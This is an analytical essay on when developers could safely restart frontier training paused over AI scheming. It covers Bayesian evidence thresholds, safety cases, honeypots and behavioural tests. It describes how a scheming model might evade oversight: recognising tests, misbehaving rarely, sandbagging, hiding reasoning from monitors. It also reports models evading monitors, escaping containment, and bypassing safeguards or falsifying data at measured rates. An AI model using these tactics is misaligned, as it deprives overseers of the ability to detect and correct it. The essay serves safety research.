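Showing that a model cannot scheme also shows that it is not scheming, but that finding stops holding as scaling makes models more capable. A developer that relied on it would have to stop the run at intervals and test again. If the developer could instead show that a model was able to scheme but did not, it would learn something about the model's aims, and perhaps about the training method that produced them. It could not learn this from a finding of inability.

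A developer that claims scheming could not cause a catastrophe does not have to rule out scheming. OpenAI in effect relied on something close to this claim in October 2026, when it restarted with stronger containment and did not claim that its models were aligned. Engineers can test this claim more directly than a claim about a model's motives, but it no longer applies once the developer sells the model or uses it outside the containment.

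The comparison with other developers' risks is the weakest claim because every developer can make it at once. Suppose ten developers each impose an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Nine together impose about 8.6 percent, and the tenth raises this to 9.6 percent. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, although the total is close to one in ten. OpenAI's clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a rival lacks them rests on a limited version of this reasoning. The comparison does show that one developer may achieve little by holding back alone, so it is a better argument for a wider pause than for a restart.

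### The standards of 2023 and 2025

Two public campaigns have set conditions for ending a pause. The earlier one, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and governments were to step in if the developers did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

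The letter's standard of safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" is less definite than it sounds. A footnote cites as legal precedent the OECD's principle that AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". A system with a known but worthwhile risk might meet that principle and still leave a reasonable doubt about its safety. The letter also calls for confidence to rise with the size of a system's potential effects, which is sensible, but it gives no scale. A scheming model could also satisfy a protocol that did not test for scheming.

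The time limit and the condition could also conflict. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute admitted that the wider work on governance would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but reassured readers that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Gan's later estimate of 12 months is consistent with that reassurance, which would not cover a pause that lasted until the work was finished. The letter does not settle whether developers could resume after six months with the protocols unfinished.

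In October 2025 the institute published a Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted before there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

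The Statement applies to superintelligence and would leave much frontier scaling unrestricted. Its prohibition has no time limit, so it continues by default. The Statement does not specify which scientists count, how many must agree or how to measure public support.

Ball objected specifically to the exit condition. In an exchange reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he wrote that he would have stayed silent about a call never to build superintelligence, but could not see how research would proceed under "until proven safe". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, was surprised because he supposed the condition was there to win over people like Ball. The blogger thezvi, who signed the Statement, doubts anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A reader of his post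 asked whether any technology had ever met both conditions.

A scientific consensus would at least be difficult for one company to manufacture. But it could form slowly, or for poor reasons, for instance because scientists had found no scheming with tests that could not have detected it.

A different objection to requiring public buy-in is that a public mandate is the wrong test of a technical question. Voters cannot inspect a model's internal computations, and their approval would not stop a model from scheming. They might also reject a restart for reasons unrelated to scheming. Ball warned in his debate with Tegmark that an AI licensing system would come under pressure to protect jobs and established businesses, and a referendum on restarting would face the same pressure.

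The objection is a good reason not to ask the public whether a model is scheming. It does not show that experts should decide how large a risk everyone else must bear, which is a question about values as well as evidence. A public body could set the acceptable risk in advance and leave technical judges to decide whether the evidence shows that the risk is within that limit. The institute's own poll, which Hardin reports, suggests that many people would accept this division of labour: 64% of the Americans polled thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

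### What it takes to get from 10 percent to 0.1 percent

Neither "reasonable doubt" nor "broad consensus" is a number, but anyone who does choose a number can work out how strong the evidence must be. The calculation uses odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

odds of scheming after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing this evidence from a schemer ÷ chance of seeing it from an honest model)

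A 10 percent probability of scheming is odds of 1 to 9, and a 0.1 percent probability is odds of 1 to 999. Getting from the first to the second means dividing the odds by 111 (999 ÷ 9). The developer therefore needs evidence about 111 times more likely to come from an honest model than from a schemer. If honest models almost always produce that evidence, it is strong enough only if fewer than 1 in 110 schemers would produce it too.

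The invented test used earlier to illustrate false restarts falls well short. An honest model passes it 80 percent of the time and a schemer 40 percent. Because an honest model is only twice as likely to pass, a pass lowers the probability of scheming from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent. Reaching 0.1 percent would take passes on seven such independent tests, which an honest model would manage only 21 percent of the time.

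Tests of scheming are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that 5 percent of schemers could recognise every test in a set and behave well throughout. A perfect record would then be at most 20 times as likely from an honest model as from a schemer. If the probability of scheming started at 10 percent, it could not fall below about 0.55 percent, however many similar tests the evaluators added. To lower it further, they would need evidence that did not depend on the model being unaware of the test.

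The strength of evidence needed also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who starts at Carlsmith's 25 percent needs evidence 333 times more likely to come from an honest model than from a scheming one to reach 0.1 percent, while someone who starts at 1 percent needs a factor of only about 10. Two experts could therefore agree about a set of test results but disagree about restarting. An exit criterion with a numerical threshold should fix the starting estimate before the results arrive, when nobody knows which estimate will favour their side.

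Supporters of a pause would also face a heavy burden if they had to prove scheming. To raise its probability from 10 to 90 percent, they would need evidence 81 times as likely to come from a scheming model as from one that isn't scheming. Much realistic evidence would be too weak to meet either standard, and in those cases the outcome would depend on which side had the burden of proof.

A developer needs less evidence against scheming if it can also show that its containment works. If the probability of scheming is 0.1 percent, and a schemer would have a 1 percent chance of defeating the containment and causing a catastrophe, the overall risk from scheming is 1 in 100,000. That equals the limit Wasil and colleagues suggested for loss of control. With the same containment, a developer facing a limit of 1 in 10,000 would only have to lower the probability of scheming to 1 percent. Starting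 from 10 percent, that takes evidence with a Bayes factor of 11. The choice of limit remains open. In their sample safety case, also an illustration, Buhl and colleagues treat a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people as unacceptable.

### A fixed limit or a price on waiting

All these thresholds belong to an absolute rule: resume when the risk is below a fixed level. The alternative is a marginal rule, which compares the benefit of waiting a little longer with the cost. Under the marginal rule, developers stay paused as long as

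risk removed by waiting × loss from a catastrophe > cost of waiting.

Risk here means the probability that restarting leads to a catastrophe, which is lower than the probability of scheming if some schemers would do no great harm. Suppose that this risk starts at 10 percent, that a month of waiting does 1 unit of harm and that a catastrophe does 1,000. Waiting another month is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. The absolute rule has a limit of 0.1 percent.

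| What the pause teaches | Absolute rule | Marginal rule, applied month by month |
|---|---|---|
| Research halves the risk every month | Restart after 7 months, at 0.08 percent | Restart after 6 months, at 0.16 percent |
| Nothing | Never restart | Restart at once, at 10 percent |
| Nothing for 11 months, then a discovery that cuts the risk to 1 percent | Still paused after a year | Restart at once, at 10 percent |

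The rules nearly agree when research goes well but disagree completely when researchers learn nothing by waiting. In that case, the marginal rule calls for an immediate restart, however terrible the catastrophe would be, because waiting does not make it any less likely. This is logical if training is certain to resume one day, since waiting would only delay the same risk. The absolute rule allows for the possibility that training never resumes.

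The disagreement is therefore partly about whether giving up frontier scaling is a real option. If it is, decision-makers also have to compare the total risk with the total loss from a permanent halt. At a 10 percent risk, the expected loss from a catastrophe in the example is 100 units, and the loss from a halt would exceed that after 100 months. If a catastrophe were 100 times worse, a halt would take more than 800 years to do as much harm. Bostrom and his critics differ largely over these quantities. He counts the deaths of people now alive as a harm of waiting, while someone concerned with all future generations would put the loss from a catastrophe far higher.

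The marginal rule can fail when applied one month at a time, as the discovery in the table's last row shows. A year of waiting costs 12 units and removes 9 percentage points of risk, worth 90 units, but the rule ends the pause in the first month because that month alone removes no risk. Research often advances in this uneven way, so decision-makers should compare the cost and benefit of whole programmes of work, such as a year spent developing a new way to inspect models.

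Waiting can also add risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of running existing models, which builds up month by month, from the danger of creating more capable ones. A pause in scaling stops only the second. If safety research achieves nothing, a longer pause only adds months of exposure to models already in use, which matters if one of them may be scheming. An absolute rule that ignored this could prolong the danger it was meant to prevent, unless developers also restricted the existing models.

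Both rules need an estimate of how quickly safety research reduces risk, and nobody has measured this. Gan considers a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1 percent and to delay development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot catch up. In the scenario, safety research must halve the final model's danger almost six times. Even if the developer devoted all its computing power to safety, that would take more than 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator would have to break one of the two promises.

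## A safety case against scheming

A developer that carries the burden of proof has to present its argument in a form that others can check. Engineers in dangerous industries do this with a safety case. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other industries, including car-making and healthcare, adopted it later, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases. *Safety Cases* adapted the method to advanced AI in 2024. Buhl and colleagues think developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it, as well as to deploy.

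### How the parts fit together

A safety case starts from a top claim about one activity in one setting, such as that continuing a certain training run for three months inside a certain facility carries less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe. The claim does not cover running the model elsewhere or for longer. Sub-claims divide the top claim into testable parts, and evidence such as test results, security records and experiments supports them. The case also rests on assumptions, which the argument needs but does not prove.

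Evidence supports a claim only through an argument. Suppose a model has passed 1,000 tests for hidden goals. To conclude that it has none, the developer must argue that a model with hidden goals would have failed some of the tests, which assumes that the model could not recognise the tests. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published example of a safety case, about cyberattacks, for placing evidence directly under a claim without an argument to connect them. The same omission in a case about scheming would hide the hardest step, which is showing that the tests would have exposed a scheming model.

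A defeater is a finding that invalidates a step in the argument. Some defeaters contradict a claim, as when a model that is supposedly not scheming tries to copy its weights to an outside server. Others undermine the evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false. If the developer learns that the model recognised most of its 1,000 tests as tests, it can no longer cite the passes as evidence, even though it has not learned that the model is scheming. This second kind is likely to be more common here, because a model that schemes successfully leaves little evidence that would contradict the claim. A developer that reopens its case only when it has proof of scheming will therefore miss most of the reasons to reopen it.

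### What a developer could argue

Balesni and colleagues divide the risk into three factors:

chance that scheming causes an unacceptable outcome = chance that the model can scheme × chance that it will, if it can × chance of an unacceptable outcome, if it does.

With invented values of 90, 10 and 1 percent, the result is 0.09 percent, or about 1 in 1,100. A developer can reduce it by lowering any one factor. Balesni and colleagues use the formula to organise the reasoning and warn that real estimates would very likely be miscalibrated. A single error can also distort the estimates of all three factors, since a model that deliberately underperforms could appear incapable of scheming, unlikely to attempt it and harmless.

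The "scheming inability" argument concerns the first factor. To scheme, a model must be able to recognise that an overseer with opposing goals can stop it from achieving its own. It must also be able to respond by pretending to cooperate, by evading or disempowering the overseer, or by changing the overseer's goals. The developer gives the model a goal and a strong incentive to scheme, then tests whether it can reason in this way. The developer also tests how well the model can conceal this reasoning, which may appear plainly in its written output, appear there in disguise, or take place entirely in its internal computations.

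In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought that frontier models were close to having this ability, though only in ways that were easy to oversee. Developers would struggle to make the argument for the leading models of late 2026. For instance, GPT-6.2 Astra could evade monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests.

Harm inability, which concerns the last factor, is the developer's argument that the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome even if it schemed and nobody tried to stop it. Testers already look for dangerous skills such as hacking and weapons development, mostly because people might misuse them. Balesni and colleagues add skills that matter more for scheming: sabotaging AI systems, distorting the results of AI research, and persuading or coercing powerful individuals. This argument is also becoming harder to make. A company that treats its model as a possible critical threat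 in cybersecurity, as OpenAI did with Astra, can't easily argue that the same model is incapable of unacceptable harm.

Both inability arguments assume that the developer has listed every relevant ability, that its tests are realistic and cover the whole list, and that the tests bring out the model's best performance. A scheming model threatens the last assumption most directly. The main remedy is to train the model on examples of excellent performance on half of the test tasks and then test it on the other half. A model that has learned to do well on very similar tasks should find it hard to feign incompetence.

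The remedy works only if the model cannot resist the training, the examples come from a source at least as capable as the model, and the examples suit the model's best way of working. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that solves physics problems better by simulation than by derivation. If every example is a derivation, the training will steer the model away from its stronger method, and the test will understate its ability.

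Harm control is the argument that monitoring and other restrictions would prevent serious harm even if the model schemes. It assumes that the people who tested those restrictions attacked them at least as skilfully as the model could.

A pause over scheming is mainly about the middle factor, whether a capable model will scheme, but Balesni and colleagues are least willing to rely on that factor. They wrote that there was little agreement on how to make a strong argument for alignment, or on whether anyone could, so evidence of alignment should play only a supporting role in a case that rests mainly on inability or control.

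A safety case can use honeypots, among other evidence. These are staged opportunities to misbehave that are meant to look real. A schemer might pass up a honeypot because it suspects a test, or because it thinks the opportunity is not worth the risk of getting caught. It might also act only rarely. A model that takes one opportunity in 10,000 has a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 honeypots without a violation. Evaluators would need about 30,000 honeypots for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one violation, even if the model never recognised a test. A widely used model might meet that many real opportunities quickly.

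Balesni and colleagues show how the arguments combine using a hypothetical AI agent that prepares training data inside a company. The agent might secretly alter the data so that a later model diverts payments. It can reason about scheming, and when told to carry out the attack in a simulation, it succeeds about half the time. Both inability arguments therefore fail, and the safety case relies on harm control. The agent's safe behavior in 99.9 percent of 1,000 honeypots provides additional support.

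In the invented case, the remaining 0.1 percent counts as a low rate of misbehaviour. That may be reasonable for a careless model, which errs about as often in use as in testing. For a suspected schemer, one violation in 1,000 should count as a defeater until someone has explained it, because a schemer has a strong incentive to misbehave rarely. Balesni and colleagues meant the example only as an illustration, and they conclude that there is "no scientific consensus" on what evidence would validate the assumptions behind any of their arguments.

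### What training would have rewarded

Another approach is to examine how a model could have acquired a hidden aim. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Anthropic, 2024) presents hypothetical arguments for models that may be able to undermine their own testing. One sketch relies on interpretability, another on control, and the third takes this approach by examining what the training rewarded. Anthropic knew of no promising way to show in general that a model was not malign, but it thought a developer might be able to rule out particular ways a model could become malign.

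The route it considered begins in pretraining. A model that learns to predict human text learns to imitate many kinds of character, some of them deceptive. Later training could then make the deceptive characters more prominent if deception earned more reward. Anthropic proposed an experiment to find out whether it does:

1. Give the model a private scratchpad for its reasoning, which the scoring system cannot see, and adjust the model so that it deceives in somewhere between 10 and 90 percent of attempts.
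2. Have a weaker, trusted model sort the attempts into deceptive and honest ones, and compare their average rewards.
3. Group the deceptive attempts by type and check whether any type earns more than honest attempts usually do.
4. Continue the training and see whether deception becomes rarer.

Comparing the types of deception matters because training can reinforce one type even when deceptive attempts receive less reward on average than honest ones. Suppose honest attempts average a reward of 0.70 and deceptive ones 0.62, but one type of deception, such as falsely reporting that a task is finished, averages 0.75. Training will tend to make that type more common while the others disappear.

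The experiment supports a conclusion only if three assumptions hold. First, the pretrained model must not already be consistently deceptive. Second, reasoning on the scratchpad must be at least as powerful as the model's internal reasoning, so that an environment that rewards hidden deception would also reward deception written on the scratchpad. Third, any training effect that makes the model more deceptive in deployment must also show up during training. Anthropic called these assumptions plausible but not watertight. It added that the scratchpad might not reflect the model's real reasoning, and that a model that deceives 1 percent of the time might continue to if training neither rewarded nor punished it.

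The sketch addresses an easier problem than a restart would pose. It assumes simple training on human preferences for a model that will monitor other models. Anthropic thought it less likely that a developer could make the case for training on long tasks with outcome-based rewards, which is central to frontier reinforcement learning. In spring 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own training environments and found that some rewarded cheating.

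The incentives argument is stronger against misconduct that training directly encourages than against a schemer of the kind Carlsmith describes, which earns the same reward as an honest model. Comparing rewards can show that deceiving people about the task earns no extra reward, but it can't rule out a goal that has not yet affected any task. Such a goal could have arisen for another reason and survived because it didn't lower the reward.

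### A case for restarting one run

In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which is the example used here. The company published no safety case for the restart, so the case below and its numbers are invented.

The top claim is that the training run can continue inside a sealed research environment until it has used 1.5 times the compute of the largest completed run, with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that scheming causes a catastrophe. The claim covers only training, so letting staff use the resulting model for their own work would require a further safety case, as would training beyond the 1.5-times limit.

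| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model is probably not scheming | Honeypots, inspection of the model's internal computations | The model recognises the tests, or commits a violation that nobody can explain |
| The run will not reward scheming | An audit of every training environment, a comparison of rewards for honest and deceptive attempts, smaller runs in the same environments | Covert cheating pays in some environment, or the scoring system has seen the model's written reasoning |
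| A change for the worse would show early | Forecasts based on the smaller runs, tests at fixed points in the large one | Results fall outside the forecast, or performance on dangerous tasks drops without explanation |
| A schemer could not cause a catastrophe during the run | Attacks on the containment by people and by earlier versions of the model | A model escapes, or finds a channel that nobody monitors |

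Suppose the evidence leaves a 1 percent chance that the starting model is scheming, and a 2 percent chance that the run would turn an honest model into a schemer without anyone noticing. The chance of an undetected schemer is then about 3 percent. If a schemer has a 0.3 percent chance of defeating the containment and causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 1 in 11,000, and the run may restart.

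Suppose the auditors find a group of environments in which covert cheating earns extra reward, and they raise the 2 percent to 10 percent. The total becomes about 1 in 3,100, which is over the limit, so the case no longer supports its claim. The developer would have to remove those environments and repeat the smaller runs before going ahead, even though nobody had shown that the model was scheming.

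An actual defeater appeared within weeks of the restart, when a model in training reached the internet on 20 September. The published accounts don't identify the run, but whichever it was, an escape from the same kind of research environment would have undermined the claim about containment. If the escape raised the chance that a schemer would cause a catastrophe from 0.3 to 5 percent, the total risk in the example would be about 1 in 670.

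Developers can also make a measurement less useful as evidence by training on it. In Anthropic's sketches, developers generally keep any measurement that the safety case will need out of training. If a developer trains a model until a detector of deceptive thoughts stops flagging it, the absence of flags is only weak evidence that the model has no such thoughts. A restart case should therefore list the tests and detectors that have influenced training and give them little weight.

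The estimates are the weakest part of the example. Someone who starts from Carlsmith's 25 percent estimate would need evidence 33 times as likely to come from an honest model as from a schemer to accept 1 percent for the starting model. The 2 percent is even harder to justify because it describes something that has not happened yet.

### From the present model to the next

Unlike most safety cases, a restart case concerns a system that does not exist yet. In their alignment arguments, Balesni and colleagues assume that nobody will modify the system in a way that makes it more likely to scheme, for example by training it further. In their worked case, they also assume that the agent's abilities will not increase much during use. A restart is a decision to modify the model to increase its abilities, so it puts both assumptions in doubt from the start.

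This concern has arisen in practice with GPT-6.1 Astra, an update that OpenAI decided not to release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting that the update was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, which had come out less than a month earlier. Favourable results for GPT-6 Astra had not carried over to the next version. OpenAI caught the decline before release, but the faults were visible.

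OpenAI also hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. A safety case for those runs would have to establish whether the deception came from the base model or from the training that followed. Changing the training process might avoid the deception if training caused it, but if the base model had a tendency to deceive, every new run would start with that tendency.

Developers can pause a training run at intervals and test a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. Balesni and colleagues suggest spacing these tests by general capability, using computing power, adjusted for improvements in method, as a rough measure. If a new method pushes the model past the expected level, evaluators should test additional models of intermediate capability. Performance on dangerous tasks should rise fairly smoothly, so an unexplained drop or plateau may mean that the model has begun to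 underperform on purpose.

This comparison needs reliable forecasts and a series of models that differ only in size or compute. It is better at detecting a model that starts to hide its abilities than one that hides its aims, since a schemer could let its scores rise along the expected curve while concealing its aims. Early checkpoints are the most informative because the model is still too weak to deceive its testers well. After that point, each new clean result is weaker evidence than the one before.

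A checkpoint also gives developers an earlier version of the model to return to, provided that they can trace what the later version has affected. A model in training may already have generated data for other models or graded their work. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI recommended in its September 2026 guidelines that developers be able to identify all such uses so that they can remove the effects.

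**Evidence about the training process.** Developers can study the environments and rewards for the next stage of training before the next model exists. Balesni and colleagues propose looking for features of training that produce signs of scheming in smaller or weaker models, where those signs are easier to see, and then avoiding those features. Such evidence bears directly on the future model, but relying on it means assuming that researchers have examined most of the features that matter, that an absence of warning signs means a low chance of scheming, and that findings from one training setting hold in another.

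The last assumption is doubtful even when the environments stay the same. An environment may contain a loophole that a weaker model never finds. That model gets its reward honestly, and auditors find nothing wrong. A stronger model finds the loophole, exploits it, and learns that covert cheating earns reward. Auditors can reduce this problem by having the most capable model available try to exploit the environments, but that model may be weaker than the one the training run is about to produce.

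Limiting the size of each scaling step makes evidence about the previous model more relevant to the new one, because a model trained with 10 percent more compute will usually resemble its predecessor more than one trained with ten times as much. A small step is not in itself evidence that the new model has good aims. Compute is an imperfect measure of the step's size, because a better training method can change a model greatly with the same amount of compute.

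Ten scaling steps of 1.5 times each multiply compute by about 58. If each step has a 2 percent chance of producing an undetected schemer, the chance that at least one step does is about 18 percent. A judge who approved each step separately would never see a risk above 2 percent. The safety case therefore needs a limit on total risk for the whole series, and each restart should count against it.

The three bridges work best together, in a run that uses familiar environments, stays close to its starting checkpoint and stops often. They offer much less for a new pretraining run, which starts with no checkpoint to test. Anthropic's incentives sketch assumes that someone has already shown the pretrained model not to be consistently deceptive. A developer could pretrain a series of smaller models first, but would have to argue that the tendency to scheme does not appear abruptly as models get larger.

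### What developers do now

OpenAI published guidelines for such cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026, during its 11-day pause. The guidelines propose that developers be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. They cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. In effect, the company acknowledges that evidence about one model may not hold for the next.

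Several of the guidelines would support the claim that training does not reward scheming. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should clean up their training data, penalise models that exploit their environments, and prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. Developers should also track how often the model recognises a test and set thresholds that block further progress. Such a threshold is a defeater specified in advance, since good test results cannot override it. The penalties are more doubtful evidence because they may only teach a model to conceal its cheating.

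Under other guidelines, which apply once a run has started, developers should keep tamper-proof records of what their agents do and attack their own sandboxes with checkpoints from frontier runs, after analysing whether that is safe. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically, IT之家 reports. Several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A fast stop limits the harm from misconduct that someone has noticed, but it is of little use against a scheming model that is still behaving well.

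thezvi did not know whether the proposal would be sufficient but thought that, if OpenAI fully implemented it, the result would be "miles ahead" of existing practice. By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also admits that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and so depends heavily on security and sandboxing during research. In the invented restart case, that would put most of the weight on the claim that a schemer could not cause a catastrophe during the run. The other claims would be supporting evidence, much as Balesni and colleagues recommended in 2024.

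Anthropic committed to producing a similar document in the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison of developers' policies, quotes the policy's requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. A developer could meet that requirement by arguing that its model could do little damage even if it were misaligned.

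A report on such risks also goes out of date quickly. When Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of its models' attacks on real systems, any safety case that relied on that explanation would have needed rewriting, even though the models had not changed.

### Whether such cases are worth writing

Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until the system is retired. Much of the work on AI instead concerns whether a finished model is safe to deploy. *Safety Cases*, for instance, focuses on deployment decisions. On decisions about further training, it says only that its framework could be adapted to them. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their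 development, not merely because test planes do not crash.

The criticism is especially strong for scheming, because good behaviour in a finished model is weak evidence that it isn't scheming. Records of how the model was trained, including which environments rewarded cheating and when developers removed them, are harder for the model to fake. Developers cannot reliably reconstruct these records at the end of a pause if they did not keep them during training.

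OpenAI's guidelines partly address the objection, since they apply during training, call for durable records, and make incident investigations part of the safety case. But they cover only reinforcement learning, and Feakins and colleagues also warn against writing a separate case for each stage, because decisions at one stage affect the others. A case for reinforcement learning that didn't examine the starting model could miss a hidden aim that began in pretraining. OpenAI's later system of reviews at every stage is closer to what Feakins and colleagues recommend, provided that each review re-examines the previous one's findings.

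They also want developers to document residual risk, the risk that remains after all precautions, and to name someone who accepts it. This is difficult for scheming, as their own example shows. They cite a training method from OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent, and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But those rates include only the scheming that the researchers could detect. If the training also taught the model to hide some of its scheming, the figure leaves out the hidden part, which is more dangerous.

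British regulation requires the owner of a risk to reduce it until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a standard known as "as low as reasonably practicable". Applied to a restart, this standard resembles the marginal rule, weighted in favour of waiting. It would extend a pause as long as research was reducing the risk and the burden of waiting was tolerable. Used alone, it would also permit a restart at high risk if nobody knew how to reduce that risk, so it needs a fixed upper limit on risk as well.

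Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was more sceptical, arguing in 2025 that developers are unlikely to produce safety cases offering high assurance if very powerful AI arrives soon. Feakins and colleagues report that he also objects that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they damage the way people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. A team asked to justify a restart has an incentive to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Feakins and colleagues see the same danger, which safety engineers call "paper safety", when a document merely approves a decision already made. They reply that managing a safety case properly includes collecting evidence of risk throughout development, so building the case should not compete with collecting evidence.

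Their reply answers the objection about reasoning better than the one about time. A carefully kept case can make a team record unwelcome findings, especially if the team must list the defeaters before seeing the results. But nobody has invented methods for validating a claim about a model's aims, and a safety case can't supply them. Anthropic judged in 2024 that none of its three sketches fully succeeded, and two years later OpenAI still called rigorous cases an aspiration.

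If Greenblatt is right about timing, an exit criterion that demands high assurance about a model's aims will make a pause last longer than most developers expect when they begin it. A government could accept a longer pause or allow restarts on weaker evidence. If it allows restarts on weaker evidence, it would do better to require a plain estimate of the remaining risk, with the unresolved defeaters listed, than a document written to argue that the run is safe.

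## What behavioural tests can and cannot show

In a behavioural test, evaluators put a model in a situation and record what it does. They use capability tests to find out whether a model could scheme. For instance, they might tell it to hide something, and one clear success shows that it has the ability. They use propensity tests to find out whether it schemes when nobody has told it to. If they see no scheming, as they hope, they have to decide what that result means.

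### Whether current models could scheme

To scheme well, a model needs situational awareness, which includes knowing when someone is testing or watching it. It also needs stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing. If a model clearly lacked either, its developer could resume scaling on the ground that it cannot scheme. But the leading models of late 2026 appear to have both.

Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). When testers told Astra to underperform on evaluations, it did so without alerting the monitors, including those designed to catch sandbagging. It also completed some sabotage tasks without setting off the most urgent alarm in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, found that Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test.

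METR drew a similar conclusion about earlier models after studying the most capable internal systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Such a deployment would be far short of a catastrophe, but starting one requires the ability to scheme.

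Behavioural tests may still support the narrower claim that Astra has to write out any plan too complex to work out internally. A monitor could then read the plan. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a hard task inside text about something else. Balesni and colleagues thought scheming would be much easier to detect in models that could reason only in readable language. But the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task Astra can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. A developer that relied on this limit would have to keep measuring it as training continued.

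A low score on a capability test can also mislead, because the model may be deliberately underperforming. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's own high-level biology tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi thinks the model most likely detected that it was being tested and held back on OpenAI's tests. The two sets of tests may instead measure different skills, but a developer claiming that its model lacks an ability would have to rule out deliberate underperformance.

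### Training a model not to scheme

A developer that can't claim its model is unable to scheme may try to show that it does not scheme. OpenAI and Apollo Research published the best-known experiment of this kind in September 2025. They built test environments that simulated future situations in which scheming might do harm, and counted "covert actions", cases where a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. They found problematic behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and in leading models from Google and Anthropic.

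The researchers then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read written principles against scheming and reason about them before acting. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent of cases for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained.

A pause might well end with a result like this one, after developers find covert behaviour, train against it and measure again. The fall in o3's rate of covert action from 13 percent to 0.4 percent shows that training changed how it behaved in tests, but OpenAI cautioned that growing situational awareness may have confounded the result. As an extreme example, suppose the trained o3 recognised 97 percent of its tests and behaved perfectly in those, but still acted covertly in 13 percent of the rest. Its measured rate would be about 0.4 percent, as reported, even though its behaviour when it didn't suspect a test had not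 improved at all. Nothing in the published results suggests that this happened, but the two rates alone can't rule it out, and a developer would be most likely to cite those rates.

Covert actions are only a proxy for scheming. A model may withhold information just to look competent, and a scheming model that is waiting for a better opportunity might not lie in a test at all.

### What the newest models did

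OpenAI ran a larger set of propensity tests on GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. It built several of them after training, so the model could not have learned the answers. Outside evaluators ran other tests. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. The last row uses later figures from the UK AI Security Institute, as reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

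| Misconduct tested | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying or bypassing an action that an automated safety reviewer had blocked | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an off-limits system planted in a very hard hacking test | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsifying data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
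| Completing an attack on outside software during a simulated hacking test | UK AI Security Institute | 6.3% | 29.2% |

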